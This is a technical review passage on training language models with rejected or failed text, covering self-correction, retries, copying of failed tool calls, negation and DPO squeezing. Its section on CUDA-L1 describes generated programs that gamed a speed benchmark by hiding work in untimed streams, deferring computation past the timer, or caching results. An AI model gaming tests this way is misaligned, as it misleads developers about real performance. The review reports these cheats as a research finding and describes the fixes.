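Like the reference answer's reward in PIT, r₁ is already fixed when the model writes the revision, so it can't affect which revision earns the most. On average, the bonus affects the revision as if r₂ counted eleven times. This gives good revisions more weight relative to good first answers and to the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

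If the first answer also received credit for the bonus, a wrong answer followed by a right one would receive a total reward of 11, compared with 2 for two right answers. Training could then teach the model to give a wrong answer first.

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points on MATH and by 9.1 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On MATH, revisions were 11.2 points less accurate than first answers before training and about 4.4 points more accurate afterwards. With Pair-SFT, revisions were already 1.8 points more accurate than first answers. Most of SCoRe's gain on MATH therefore comes from no longer changing right answers to wrong ones, which SFT could largely achieve too.

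The results on extra computation are more favourable. For the same total number of sampled solutions, using some for revisions worked better than sampling only independent answers. PIT and Aligner lacked a convincing comparison of this kind. But the Gemini models in these experiments are now old, so the size of the gains doesn't reliably indicate how much the method would improve a current model.

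### Earlier programs and their scores

In some tasks, one correct answer can be better than another. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. They tested it on KernelBench, which has 250 tasks, each with a reference program. The model has to write a program that produces the same output in less time.

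The model first learned to write working programs through SFT and then through repeated filtering of its own attempts. Li and colleagues found filtering more stable than a version of reinforcement learning that used a baseline and so penalised failures. They suspect the penalties caused instability because so many programs still failed at this stage.

The last stage, which they call contrastive reinforcement learning, works as follows:

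1. The prompt contains the task and two earlier programs with their speed scores.
2. The model writes an analysis of which program is faster and why, then a plan, then a new program.
3. An automatic test checks the new program and measures its speed-up, which is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's.
4. GRPO updates the weights, with the speed-up as the reward. Working programs and their scores go into a database for later prompts.

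Training therefore uses each score twice, to change the weights and as information in a prompt. The reward applies to the whole response, so training also favours analyses that tend to precede fast programs. Only working programs enter the database, so the rejected text in the prompt always consists of working but slower programs.

To choose the two examples, Li and colleagues sort the database into buckets of programs with similar scores. The chance of drawing bucket i is

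P(i) = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

where sᵢ is the bucket's average score and τ controls how strongly the choice favours fast programs. With three buckets that average 1, 2 and 3, and τ at 1, the chances are 9%, 24% and 67%. (The published formula also subtracts the average of all the buckets from each score, but that cancels out.) The method draws two different buckets and takes a random program from each, so the examples tend to be fast and differ in speed.

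Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use nearly the same name for an unrelated method. They train an agent to reach a chosen goal state by learning which states its actions lead to. A network scores combinations of a current state, an action and a later state. The positive examples use later states from the same run, and the negative examples use states that followed another randomly chosen state and action. These negatives are unrelated states, whereas CUDA-L1 compares better and worse answers to the same task. After training, the agent picks the action with the highest score for its goal.

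### Which examples helped

Li and colleagues also trained with plain GRPO (without examples or analysis) and, separately, with two randomly drawn examples. The table gives speed-ups over the KernelBench reference programs and the number of tasks on which the new program was more than 1% faster.

| Last stage of training | Mean speed-up | Median speed-up | Tasks sped up, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
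| None (SFT and filtering only) | 1.36 | 1.09 | 175 |
| GRPO without examples | 2.41 | 1.33 | 207 |
| GRPO with random examples | 2.14 | 1.21 | 186 |
| GRPO with examples from speed buckets | 3.12 | 1.42 | 226 |

Examples from speed buckets did best on every measure, although the difference in means overstates their advantage. One program ran 120 times as fast as its reference, which by itself adds almost 0.5 to the mean. The median rose only from 1.33 to 1.42.

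Random examples gave worse results than no examples, so having earlier attempts to compare is not enough. The bucket method picks faster programs and also guarantees a difference in speed, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. If faster examples explain the whole gain, the model may mainly be building on good programs and learning little from the slower ones. A prompt with two equally fast programs would test this, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

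Examples also helped models whose weights did not change. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, sped up 18 tasks when it wrote programs directly and 162 when it used an evolutionary search, comparing up to four high-scoring earlier programs before writing a new one. The search also gave the model repeated attempts, which probably account for some of the improvement.

### Speed-ups that came from cheating

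Some of the early gains in CUDA-L1 were false. KernelBench timed only the processor's main stream, or queue of work. In the initial training, 82 of the 250 programs moved work to other streams, where the timer did not count it. The average speed-up appeared to be 18 times. Li and colleagues changed the test so that the timer waits for every stream to finish.

Users on GitHub also found that some programs returned an object that postponed the calculation until the correctness check, after timing had ended. Other programs reduced the size of the task or reused stored results from earlier inputs. Li and colleagues added checks for postponed work and a second model that inspects a program whenever the reward jumps. Its prompt includes the three most similar known cheats. They also limited how much a very high reward could affect training.

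A false score can do more damage here than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the method prefers high-scoring programs as examples. If a program that got a high score by cheating enters the database, the method may keep using it as an example for new programs.

The results also depend on the reference program. When the reference code used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that reduces the overhead of launching work on the processor, CUDA-L1's programs had a median speed-up of 1.20 times and were faster on 147 of 229 tasks.

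### Using retries to teach first answers

A model that needs earlier attempts in its prompt is of limited use when only the first answer counts. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using retries to create training examples for first attempts. The method is meant for mathematics and for tasks with many steps, such as buying a product in a simulated web shop.

The model uses half of its sampling budget for ordinary attempts. It then reads each attempt along with feedback from the environment, such as an error message, and writes a diagnosis that identifies the cause of the problem and the step where it began. Unless the attempt was fully successful, the model restarts from that step with the diagnosis in its prompt. The training data combines the original steps before the restart with the new steps after it and omits the diagnosis, so the model learns to take the better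 steps without advice.

Reinforcement learning then compares the original attempts and the retries in one group. A failed attempt therefore serves both as input for the diagnosis and as text with a negative advantage. The gradient excludes the part that the original and the retry share, because it contains no information about why one did better. Shi and colleagues also use SFT on diagnoses and retries that led to a higher reward, so that the model stays able to diagnose and correct its attempts.

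On difficult tasks, penalties from many failures can outweigh the few successes. Shi and colleagues therefore multiply positive advantages by 3, except that an attempt with the highest reward gets an advantage of exactly 3. When rewards are only 0 or 1, every success gets an advantage of 3. If four of eight attempts succeed, the advantage of each success rises from 1 to 3. If only one succeeds, its advantage rises from about 2.6 to 3. The rule thus raises the advantage of a success least in groups where successes are rare, even though it was designed for those groups.

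Shi and colleagues report relative improvements of 5% to 52% over other methods on three simulated environments and a range of mathematics tests. A 52% relative improvement would, for example, raise a success rate of 20% to about 30%. These improvements are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the retries contributed apart from the changes to the gradient and the advantages.

### Failed solutions from a stronger model

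Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test the transfer to first answers more directly in *ReflectRL*. They collected 69,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 that an automatic checker had marked wrong. They then trained smaller models on the same mathematics problems with GRPO, at first including these failed solutions in some of the prompts.

The model writes eight answers to each problem. At the start of training, it writes four with the failed solution in its prompt and four from the problem alone. The share written with a failed solution then declines smoothly to zero by about step 250. GRPO calculates the advantages over all eight answers together, and its loss function stays the same throughout training.

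For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 37.0% with GRPO alone and 42.4% with ReflectRL. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it rose from 38.4% to 43.5%. The tests gave the model only the problem, so these are gains in first answers. The gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which went from 20.5% to 21.8%, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which went from 27.2% to 28.8%.

The gains outside mathematics are probably smaller than they look. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on three other benchmarks rose from 20.9% to 40.0%, mostly because of ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, where accuracy rose from 22.5% to 65.4%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model trained with GRPO alone may have had trouble with the answer format. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points.

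Bi and colleagues also ran the control that was missing from the studies of Aligner, PIT and SRPO. They compared accuracy with and without a failed solution in the prompt, and varied the source of that solution. DeepSeek-R1's failures on the same problem raised accuracy substantially. Its failures on other problems, matched for length, lowered accuracy, so the benefit did not come from longer prompts. Failures from a weaker model also lowered accuracy, and the tested model's own failures helped only a little.

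DeepSeek-R1's failed solutions usually began with a long stretch of good reasoning, and a model given those steps has less left to solve. This weakens the case for learning from one's own mistakes. But when Bi and colleagues separated the parts of a failed solution, both the correct beginning and the faulty section contributed. Shuffling the text or showing only its final answer made accuracy worse than showing nothing.

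Correct steps are probably only part of the explanation. When Bi and colleagues instead put the stronger model's correct solutions in the prompt, accuracy rose early in training and then collapsed, as the model moved too far from its starting point. Training with failed solutions remained stable. Their explanation is that a failed solution gives the model useful material but still requires it to find and fix an error.

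However, the checker may have rejected some correct solutions, so the label "failed" may not always be accurate. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the number that gives a quotient of 10 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 20. DeepSeek-R1 is unlikely to have missed the answer, 210, and the only objection in the smaller model's response is to how the earlier solution checked the division. The prompt describes the text as a reference solution and includes a warning that even strong solutions may contain mistakes, but it doesn't label this one wrong.

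A second version of the method keeps the failed text out of the learning model's prompt. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct writes an answer from the problem alone and learns to match the token probabilities that a 7-billion-parameter teacher assigns to that answer. The teacher's prompt includes the failed solution for a declining share of the problems. This raised the smaller model's average on the mathematics benchmarks from 26.7% to 29.0%. The teacher evidently passed on some of the benefit, although the useful information still came from DeepSeek-R1.

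### When only the fact of failure counts

ReAPO uses the model's own failures. The model answers a problem, and if the checker marks the answer wrong, the model is told so and asked to try something else, with one retry in the main experiments. The aim is to reduce the expected number of failed attempts before the first success, which also encourages correct first answers.

The derivation starts with an unlimited number of retries. Let qₘ be the chance that attempt m succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, let aₘ be the chance that the model needs attempt m at all, and let cₘ be the expected number of further attempts if attempt m fails. Then the gradient that reduces the expected number of failures is

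Σ aₘ × cₘ × ∇qₘ

summed over all attempts m. Improving an attempt matters more if the model often reaches it and if failing there would lead to many more attempts. For example, if the first attempt succeeds with probability p and every later one with probability q, the expected number of failures is (1 − p)/q. With both at 25%, the model fails three times on average before it succeeds.

Because cₘ is hard to estimate, Dao and colleagues assume that a failed attempt affects the next one only through the fact that it failed, and that cₘ is the same for every attempt. Under these assumptions, each attempt should receive credit only for its own result. ReAPO puts all first attempts and retries for a problem into one group and calculates advantages as GRPO does.

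Suppose the model solves a problem on its first attempt in one run, but fails and then succeeds in another. The three attempts have rewards of 1, 0 and 1, so their advantages are about +0.7, −1.4 and +0.7, and the failed attempt is penalized even though the retry succeeds. If each run received one reward for its final result, both would score 1 and every advantage would be zero. ReAPO also gives a successful retry no more credit than a correct first answer, whereas SCoRe's bonus gives a successful correction much more.

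The first assumption makes the wording of the failed answer irrelevant, which conflicts with the idea that a model learns by comparing its attempts. Dao and colleagues themselves call the assumption overly conservative. It clearly doesn't hold for DeepSeek-R1's failures in ReflectRL, where the source and wording mattered a great deal. It may be a fair approximation for a model's own failures, which helped very little in ReflectRL.

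ReAPO still leaves the failed answer in the prompt, and there are signs that the model uses it. During the training of Qwen3-4B-Base, the share of retries that exactly repeated the failed answer quickly fell to nearly zero. In a separate test on AIME 2025, Dao and colleagues compared independent answers with pairs of attempts in which the retry followed a failure. Independent answers did slightly better with very few samples, but with many, the pairs reached the same success rate with about 1.7 times fewer answers. Some of this may come from telling the model that its answer was wrong, and none of the ablations keeps that message while removing the failed text.

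The main tests measured first answers, with no checker at test time. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 21.1% after GRPO and 22.0% after ReAPO, while Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 28.8% after GRPO and 31.0% after ReAPO. The larger model's results come from step 500, after which scores declined on several tests under both methods. Because ReAPO's two attempts share one length limit, more than half of its runs on this model reached that limit near the end of training, compared with under 10% for GRPO.

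Retries also give ReAPO more answers to learn from, so Dao and colleagues compared it with GRPO using twice as many independent answers. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the usual length limit, both scored 22.1%. With twice the length limit, ReAPO scored 23.4% and GRPO 22.8%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run. For this model, ReAPO's main benefit over plain sampling was that it generated about 20 to 30% fewer tokens. The evidence for better accuracy is stronger for Qwen3-0.6B-Base, where ReAPO beat GRPO with twice as many answers over eight runs on school mathematics problems.

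On the same small model, retrying after every answer used more tokens and gave lower accuracy than retrying only after failures. Giving a whole run one shared reward also worked less well. Dao and colleagues also tested SCoRe's second stage without its first and scored its revisions. This version was less accurate than ReAPO on a single try but slightly more likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 tries.

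A model that is better at retrying is not necessarily better at first answers. Dao and colleagues discuss another method from 2026, CAL-GRPO, which trains a model to succeed in at least one of several attempts. It gives each attempt more weight when later ones are likely to fail. On MATH, a model trained with CAL-GRPO corrected more failed answers than one trained with a simpler method that credited each attempt separately, but it got fewer first answers right.

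## Whether a model avoids rejected text in its prompt or copies it

When a model retries a problem, its failed answer is usually in the prompt. Language models tend to repeat sequences from their input, so the model becomes more likely to reuse the failed answer's wording. But the label or error message next to that answer pushes the model towards a different one. For example, if the weight-loss summary follows the word "Bad" in the prompt, the label makes the model less likely to write that summary again, while its tendency to copy has the opposite effect.

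Liu and colleagues hid random tokens during Chain of Hindsight training to discourage copying, but they did not measure whether the tendency to copy rejected text was stronger than the tendency to avoid it. The best measurements come from agents, which are language models that call tools such as a calendar or a file system. When a call fails, the program that runs the agent usually adds the call and its error message to the transcript, and the model continues from there. Developers expect the error message to make the same mistake less likely.

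### Measuring copying and meaning separately

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this expectation by measuring the corrective gain of a failure record, which is the fall in the failed call's log-probability once the transcript contains the record:

gain = log p(failed call | context) − log p(failed call | context, failed call, error message)

With a positive gain, the record makes the model less likely to repeat the call. With a negative gain, a repeat becomes more likely.

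To separate the two effects, Gumaan also replaced the error message with a neutral one, such as "Call recorded", which doesn't reveal whether the call worked:

copying term = log p(failed call | context, failed call, neutral message) − log p(failed call | context)

meaning term = log p(failed call | context, failed call, error message) − log p(failed call | context, failed call, neutral message)

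The copying term and the meaning term add up to the negative of the gain. If a model tends to copy but also learns from the error message, the copying term is positive and the meaning term is negative.

Gumaan tested six very small instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The main setting was a simulated office with twelve tools. Fixed rules turned correct tool calls into failing ones, for instance by dropping a required argument, so the mistakes were the same for every model. Gumaan used the models as released, without training them on pairs of failed and corrected calls.

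In the table, the two terms are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. The repeat probability compares the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model repeated the failed call exactly when it always chose its most likely next token.

| Model | Copying term | Meaning term | Repeat probability before | Repeat probability after | Exact repeats after |
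|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 21.7 | 2.2 | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 16.1 | 2.5 | 12% | 75% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.3 | 2.8 | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 3.3 | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.7 | 2.2 | 5% | 48% | 27% |

The gain was negative for all six models. On average, the repeat probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and the odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of 2.8. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its words with the failed one, but the log-probability of the failed call rose by 13 nats more. Nearly all the exact repeats came from the SmolLM2 family, so exact repetition may depend on how that family was trained.

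Copying accounted for 83% of the average effect. The meaning term was positive too, so the error messages made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because they repeat the names of the tool and the argument. In a second setting, three of the models had to repair Python programs. The interpreter's error message did make the failed program less likely, but copying had a stronger effect, by a median ratio of about 61 to 1.

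### What reduced repetition

If copying causes the problem, rewording the error message should make little difference. In tests on two of the models, shortening the message to a category name or adding a hint about the right argument had no measurable effect. But quoting the failed call again in the message raised the log-probability of a repeat by 0.7 nats. Telling the model in the prompt not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability by +0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero.

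Removing the text of the failed call worked much better. Gumaan had the program that runs the agent replace the call with a short description of the tool and the kind of error. This removed 76% of the effect across the six models. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the text, not from describing the error.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own calls on 24 tasks, with up to six steps each. In two of the conditions, the model could not write any exact string that had already failed.

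| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keep both, add "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replace with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Delete the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Keep both, ban exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

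The model did not solve more tasks with either the description or the ban. In one run under the ban, it kept its wrong call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The model did solve more tasks with the instruction, but the instruction had no clear effect on repetition, and Gumaan does not explain this result.

Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition because the model always chose its most likely token, so the same context produced the same call again. The headline result came from the first tests, where fixed rules produced the failing calls and no model would have written any of them as its first choice. In these runs, the mistakes were the model's own first choices, and keeping the call and the error reduced repeats from 80% with no record to 31%. A failure record can make an unlikely mistake more likely and still make a likely one less likely. However,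 a model that sampled its tokens at random would have repeated itself less often even without the record.

### Retrying in the same context

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a mathematical model of agents that keep their failures in context. A task has T steps, and the agent succeeds only if every step does. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε₀. After any failed attempt, the leftover text raises this to ε₁. An attempt then succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T the first time and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T afterwards, so

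P(success within K attempts) = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

Yang applied the formula to published results for Verdent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Verdent solved 76.1% of the issues on one attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of solving every issue, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. The formula matches the data if later attempts succeed only 11.3% of the time. Assuming that each task takes eight steps, a step is 7.1 times as likely to fail after a failed attempt as it is on the first attempt.

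The close fit is no evidence for the theory, because Yang chose p₁ to reproduce the 81.2%. Differences in task difficulty explain the figures equally well. An agent that always solved 73% of the issues, and had an 11.3% chance on each attempt at any other issue, would also score 76.1% and 81.2% without any contamination. Yang also gives results for USEagent, which started afresh on each attempt. It solved 33.2% of its tasks on one attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas the formula for equally hard tasks predicts 86.7% within five. Yang attributes that gap to differences in task difficulty, which may also explain much of Verdent's gap.

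Yang also concludes that clearing the context before a retry always helps. This conclusion follows directly from the assumption that ε₁ is larger than ε₀, and it did not hold in Gumaan's runs, where the model made the same mistake again after its context was cleared.

*Contextual Drag* provides more direct evidence from larger models. It reports that failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10 to 20% across 11 proprietary and open models on eight reasoning tasks. The new answers also contained errors structurally similar to those in the prompt. A model can therefore copy the structure of an argument, which a ban on exact wording would not prevent.

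### Telling a model what not to write

Work on negation tests whether a model can avoid an answer when the prompt contains no earlier attempt. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models ordinary questions and negated versions of them, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a good answer. When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was about 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, two commercial models.

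The prompt about Spain doesn't contain the word "Madrid", so copying cannot explain that failure. Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of the negation through the internal activations of four open models. It weakened the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that favour some alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris". If the model was very confident in the original answer, this suppression could be too weak, and failures were indeed more frequent for confident answers. (Some models may also have treated such an odd question as a slip and answered the ordinary one.)

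*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied instructions that name the forbidden text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked to complete 2,500 prompts with one word, with or without an instruction not to use the expected word. Despite the instruction, the model used that word in 5% of samples when it had originally given it a probability below 20%, and in 44% when the original probability was 80% or more.

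Naming a word can make a model more likely to write it. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. But combining Rana's figures for successes and failures gives an average fall in probability of about 0.56 for the words that were most likely to begin with, and almost no average change for the least likely words. This agrees with the two halves of Gumaan's study, in which a warning could help more when the model was about to make the mistake anyway.

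This suggests another reason why the source of the rejected text matters when training on pairs. If the model has just written the rejected answer, it is more likely to contain the model's usual mistakes, which a warning can suppress. Rejected answers from an old dataset may introduce mistakes that the model would not have made. However, these experiments used single words and short calls, so it is uncertain how far the pattern holds for whole answers.

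### Training on text with a warning label

Instructions and error messages don't change a model's weights, but fine-tuning does. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on code with security flaws. One version of the training data presented the code as correct, and another put warnings such as "DO NOT USE" around it. Enkhbayar then gave each fine-tuned model new programming tasks in which such flaws could occur.

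| Training data | Outputs with the flawed patterns |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Indirect mentions, such as fiction about hacking | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings gave almost no protection. Enkhbayar found no statistically significant difference between the versions with and without them. But every percentage in the table is a whole number out of 30, which suggests 30 samples per version, probably too few to detect a moderate difference. The gap between 76.7% and the untrained model's 16.7% is too large to be chance.

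The loss explains the result without any failure to understand warnings. Enkhbayar's next-token training covered the flawed code as well as the warning. The chance that the model writes a warning followed by flawed code is

p(warning | task) × p(flawed code | task, warning)

and training raised both factors. Every output of the model trained on warnings did in fact contain the warning as well. The model had learned to write flawed code with a warning on it, exactly as in its training data.

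A label works better if the developer can choose it at test time. Luo and colleagues trained their feedback-conditional model on data that included wrong answers, but praise in the test prompt led it to give right ones. Enkhbayar's test prompts contained no label, and neither did the clean code in the training data, so nothing directed the model to the better code.

Enkhbayar also argues that the model represents warning about a flaw and writing one in the same way. The evidence comes from a different model, Gemma-2-2B, in which an internal feature associated with code was about equally active with and without the warning. But the model was writing flawed code in both cases, so a feature that tracks such code should be active in both. Prompts asking the fine-tuned model to be secure had no effect, but one prompt telling it that its training might be compromised reduced the flawed outputs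 to zero.

### Wrong answers next to right ones

Wrong text in a prompt can also help. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on mathematics without fine-tuning. Those with a published size had 35 to 141 billion parameters. Each prompt began with eight solved example problems in one of three forms: the right solution alone, a wrong solution followed by the right one, or a wrong solution followed by an explanation of the mistake and then the right solution.

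The examples with wrong and right solutions but no explanation did best. They beat examples with only right solutions in 85% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, and examples with explanations in 88%. Compared with examples that had only right solutions, they raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on new problems and 4.4 points when the task was to correct a wrong solution.

Adding wrong solutions makes a prompt longer, so Alazraki and colleagues also extended the prompt with only right solutions to about the same length, from eight examples to fourteen. The prompt with wrong solutions still did better in over 80% of cases. The models also explained mistakes better after seeing wrong solutions. Human experts rated these explanations 0.98 on average on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.68 after examples with only right solutions and 1.01 after examples that included explanations.

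Copying could do little harm on new problems in this experiment. The wrong solutions were for other problems, so repeating one would not have answered the question. A right solution also followed each wrong one, so the pattern for the model to continue ended in a correct answer. In contrast, an agent's transcript after a failed call contains the wrong call for the current task and no correction.

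However, wrong solutions in the prompt made the original Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere, less accurate on new problems. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 60.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 77.6% to 70.1% on ASDiv, a similar set. Cohere's updated version of the model gained slightly on both. The two versions are in the same size class, so the difference probably comes from training.

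### Keeping mistakes in context without training on them

A developer can train a model on text that contains mistakes without teaching it to make them, by removing the loss on the mistakes. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) applied this to coding agents. Filtering out runs that failed to solve their issue would discard 61% of the runs in the dataset it used, although by the researchers' count at most 24% of the steps in those failed runs were mistakes.

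Their method keeps the failed runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, acts as a critic and labels each step of a failed run as good, unnecessary or harmful. The loss is then

−Σ w × log p(step | everything before it)

where w is 0 for harmful steps and 1 for all others. The harmful steps stay in the context, so the model still learns to continue after them. This is in-context use of rejected text, applied to single steps.

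They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 5,000 successful runs, either alone or with 5,000 failed ones, and tested each model seven times on SWE-bench Verified. The last column gives the share of issues that the model solved at least once in the seven tests.

| Training data | Issues solved | Solved at least once in seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | – |
| Successful runs | 30.9% | 45.8% |
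| Successful and failed runs, loss on every step | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Successful and failed runs, no loss on harmful steps | 32.2% | 45.8% |

Training on the failed runs with the full loss gave a worse model than filtering them out. Removing the loss from the harmful steps gave a model that scored 1.3 points higher than filtering did (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). The gain is modest, since two models trained with different random seeds could differ by 1.1 points. The share of issues solved at least once did not change.

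The critic was also unreliable. In a check against human labels, it found only 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not harmful. When Slinko and colleagues also skipped the loss on supposedly harmful steps in the successful runs, the score fell to 29.4%. They did not test a version that deletes the harmful steps from the context, so the gain may come entirely from the good steps in the failed runs. The experiment shows that mistakes in the context are tolerable if the loss skips them, but not that the model learns from them.

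*SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a similar result without a critic. It searches each transcript for error messages from the terminal and removes the loss from the action that caused the error, unless the agent was reproducing a bug or running tests. This improved performance by over 2 points. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of loss on sequences of an answer, a critique and a revision. If the first answer is wrong, its tokens serve only as context. If the answer is judged correct in the critique, the model learns to stop without revising it.

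The same kind of loss failed in *Synthetic Error Injection*, but its models were less than a twentieth the size of the one Slinko and colleagues trained, and the mistakes were artificial rather than taken from a stronger model's real attempts.

### What decides the direction

The most controlled evidence is about the effect of the loss. Slinko and colleagues trained on the same runs with and without a loss on the harmful steps, and only the version without it did better than filtering. Training with a loss on bad text teaches the model to write that text, however it is labeled, unless a developer can use a better label at test time.

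The evidence on size is less consistent. In Gumaan's tests, copying weakened as SmolLM2 grew from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, but the study tested no other family at more than one size. If the trend across all six models continued, the gain would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moved that estimate between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. Yoon and colleagues observed a similar trend in Google's larger Gemma 3 models, where the share of answers repeated despite a negation fell from 61% with 4 billion parameters to 53% with 12 billion and 37% with 27 billion. The losses in *Contextual Drag*, which tested proprietary models too, suggest that size alone doesn't solve the problem.

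Copying is less risky when the prompt also shows a correction, because the model can continue from the better text. Even without a correction, copying can help if the rejected text is mostly right, as DeepSeek-R1's failed solutions often were in ReflectRL.

Training can change both effects. Yoon and colleagues reduced negation failures with a loss that requires a larger change in preference when the model is more confident in its original answer. But training on pairs doesn't automatically teach avoidance, since the revisers that Kumar and colleagues trained with supervision often left their answers unchanged. ReAPO, which penalises repeated failures, nearly eliminated exact repeats. Gumaan's six models had no comparable training in the office tasks, so their results show how small released models respond to a failed call, but not how they would respond after such training.

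## Where probability goes when a rejected answer is pushed down

Penalising a rejected answer avoids the risk that a model copies it from the prompt. But probabilities sum to one, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely, and the penalty doesn't determine which. If training makes the weight-loss summary of the pasta post less likely, the calorie summary may become more likely, but so may a third summary that is worse than both. This is the main objection to negative gradients, and it applies even to DPO, which also raises the probability of the selected text.

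### Two small examples

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt, with logits z that the softmax function converts into probabilities:

p(answer i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A gradient step of size 1 that reduces the log-probability of an answer with probability p lowers that answer's logit by 1 − p. It also raises every other answer's logit by that other answer's probability. The table shows two cases with invented numbers. Both assume that training can change each logit separately.

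| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After penalising answer 1 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| Second case, before | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| After penalising answer 3 | 79% | 21% | 0.4% |

In the first case, answer 1 loses 16 points and answer 2 gains 14 of them. That is a good result if answer 2 is right, but the penalty has hardly helped if the right answer is 3.

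In the second case, answer 3 loses only 2 percentage points, but answer 1 gains 9. The other 7 come from answer 2, even though it was not penalised. The penalty raised the logits of both remaining answers, but it raised answer 1's by more, so the odds between them rose from 2.5:1 to 3.8:1. Penalising a likely answer frees enough probability for all the others to gain, whereas penalising an unlikely one frees so little that the most likely answer grows at the expense of the rest.

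The source of the rejected text therefore matters. If the model samples its own answers, it will write answer 3 about once in fifty tries, so it will rarely receive this penalty. A fixed dataset can include such an answer no matter how unlikely the model is to write it.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the pattern in the second case the squeezing effect. They analyse how each training step on one text changes the probabilities of others. They use squeezing to explain the earlier observation that running DPO for too long on a fixed dataset makes even the desired answers less likely. Their analysis is also relevant to why DPO works better with on-policy answers.

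*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* also proposes a reason why fine-tuning can make a model more likely to answer one question with facts from the answer to another, or to keep repeating simple phrases. The summaries full of the word "when" that Rafailov and colleagues got after removing the weight from the DPO gradient may be an extreme case of this repetition.

That weight, w, shrinks once the model has learned a pair, but it doesn't reliably prevent squeezing because it measures only how far the two probabilities have moved since training began. Every pair starts with a w of 0.5, even if the reference model would almost never write the rejected text. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected text is an "easy negative". The loss on such a pair is small, but the weighting often fails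 to suppress the gradient from the rejected text. The paper attributes squeezing to this unregulated gradient rather than to an inherent flaw in preference training.

### Why the selected answer can become less likely

Squeezing in a three-answer softmax cannot fully explain likelihood displacement, because when each answer has its own logit, a DPO step on a single pair always makes the selected answer more likely. Suppose that in the second case answer 2 is the selected text and answer 3 the rejected one. A DPO step of size 1 raises answer 2's logit by 1, lowers answer 3's by 1 and leaves answer 1's unchanged. Answer 2's probability then rises from 28% to about 52%.

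Training does not adjust a real model's logits separately. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed how much this matters in about the simplest setting possible. They asked models to say in one token whether they agreed with a statement. After SFT on the selected tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the selected token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

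| Model | Selected over rejected | Selected token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
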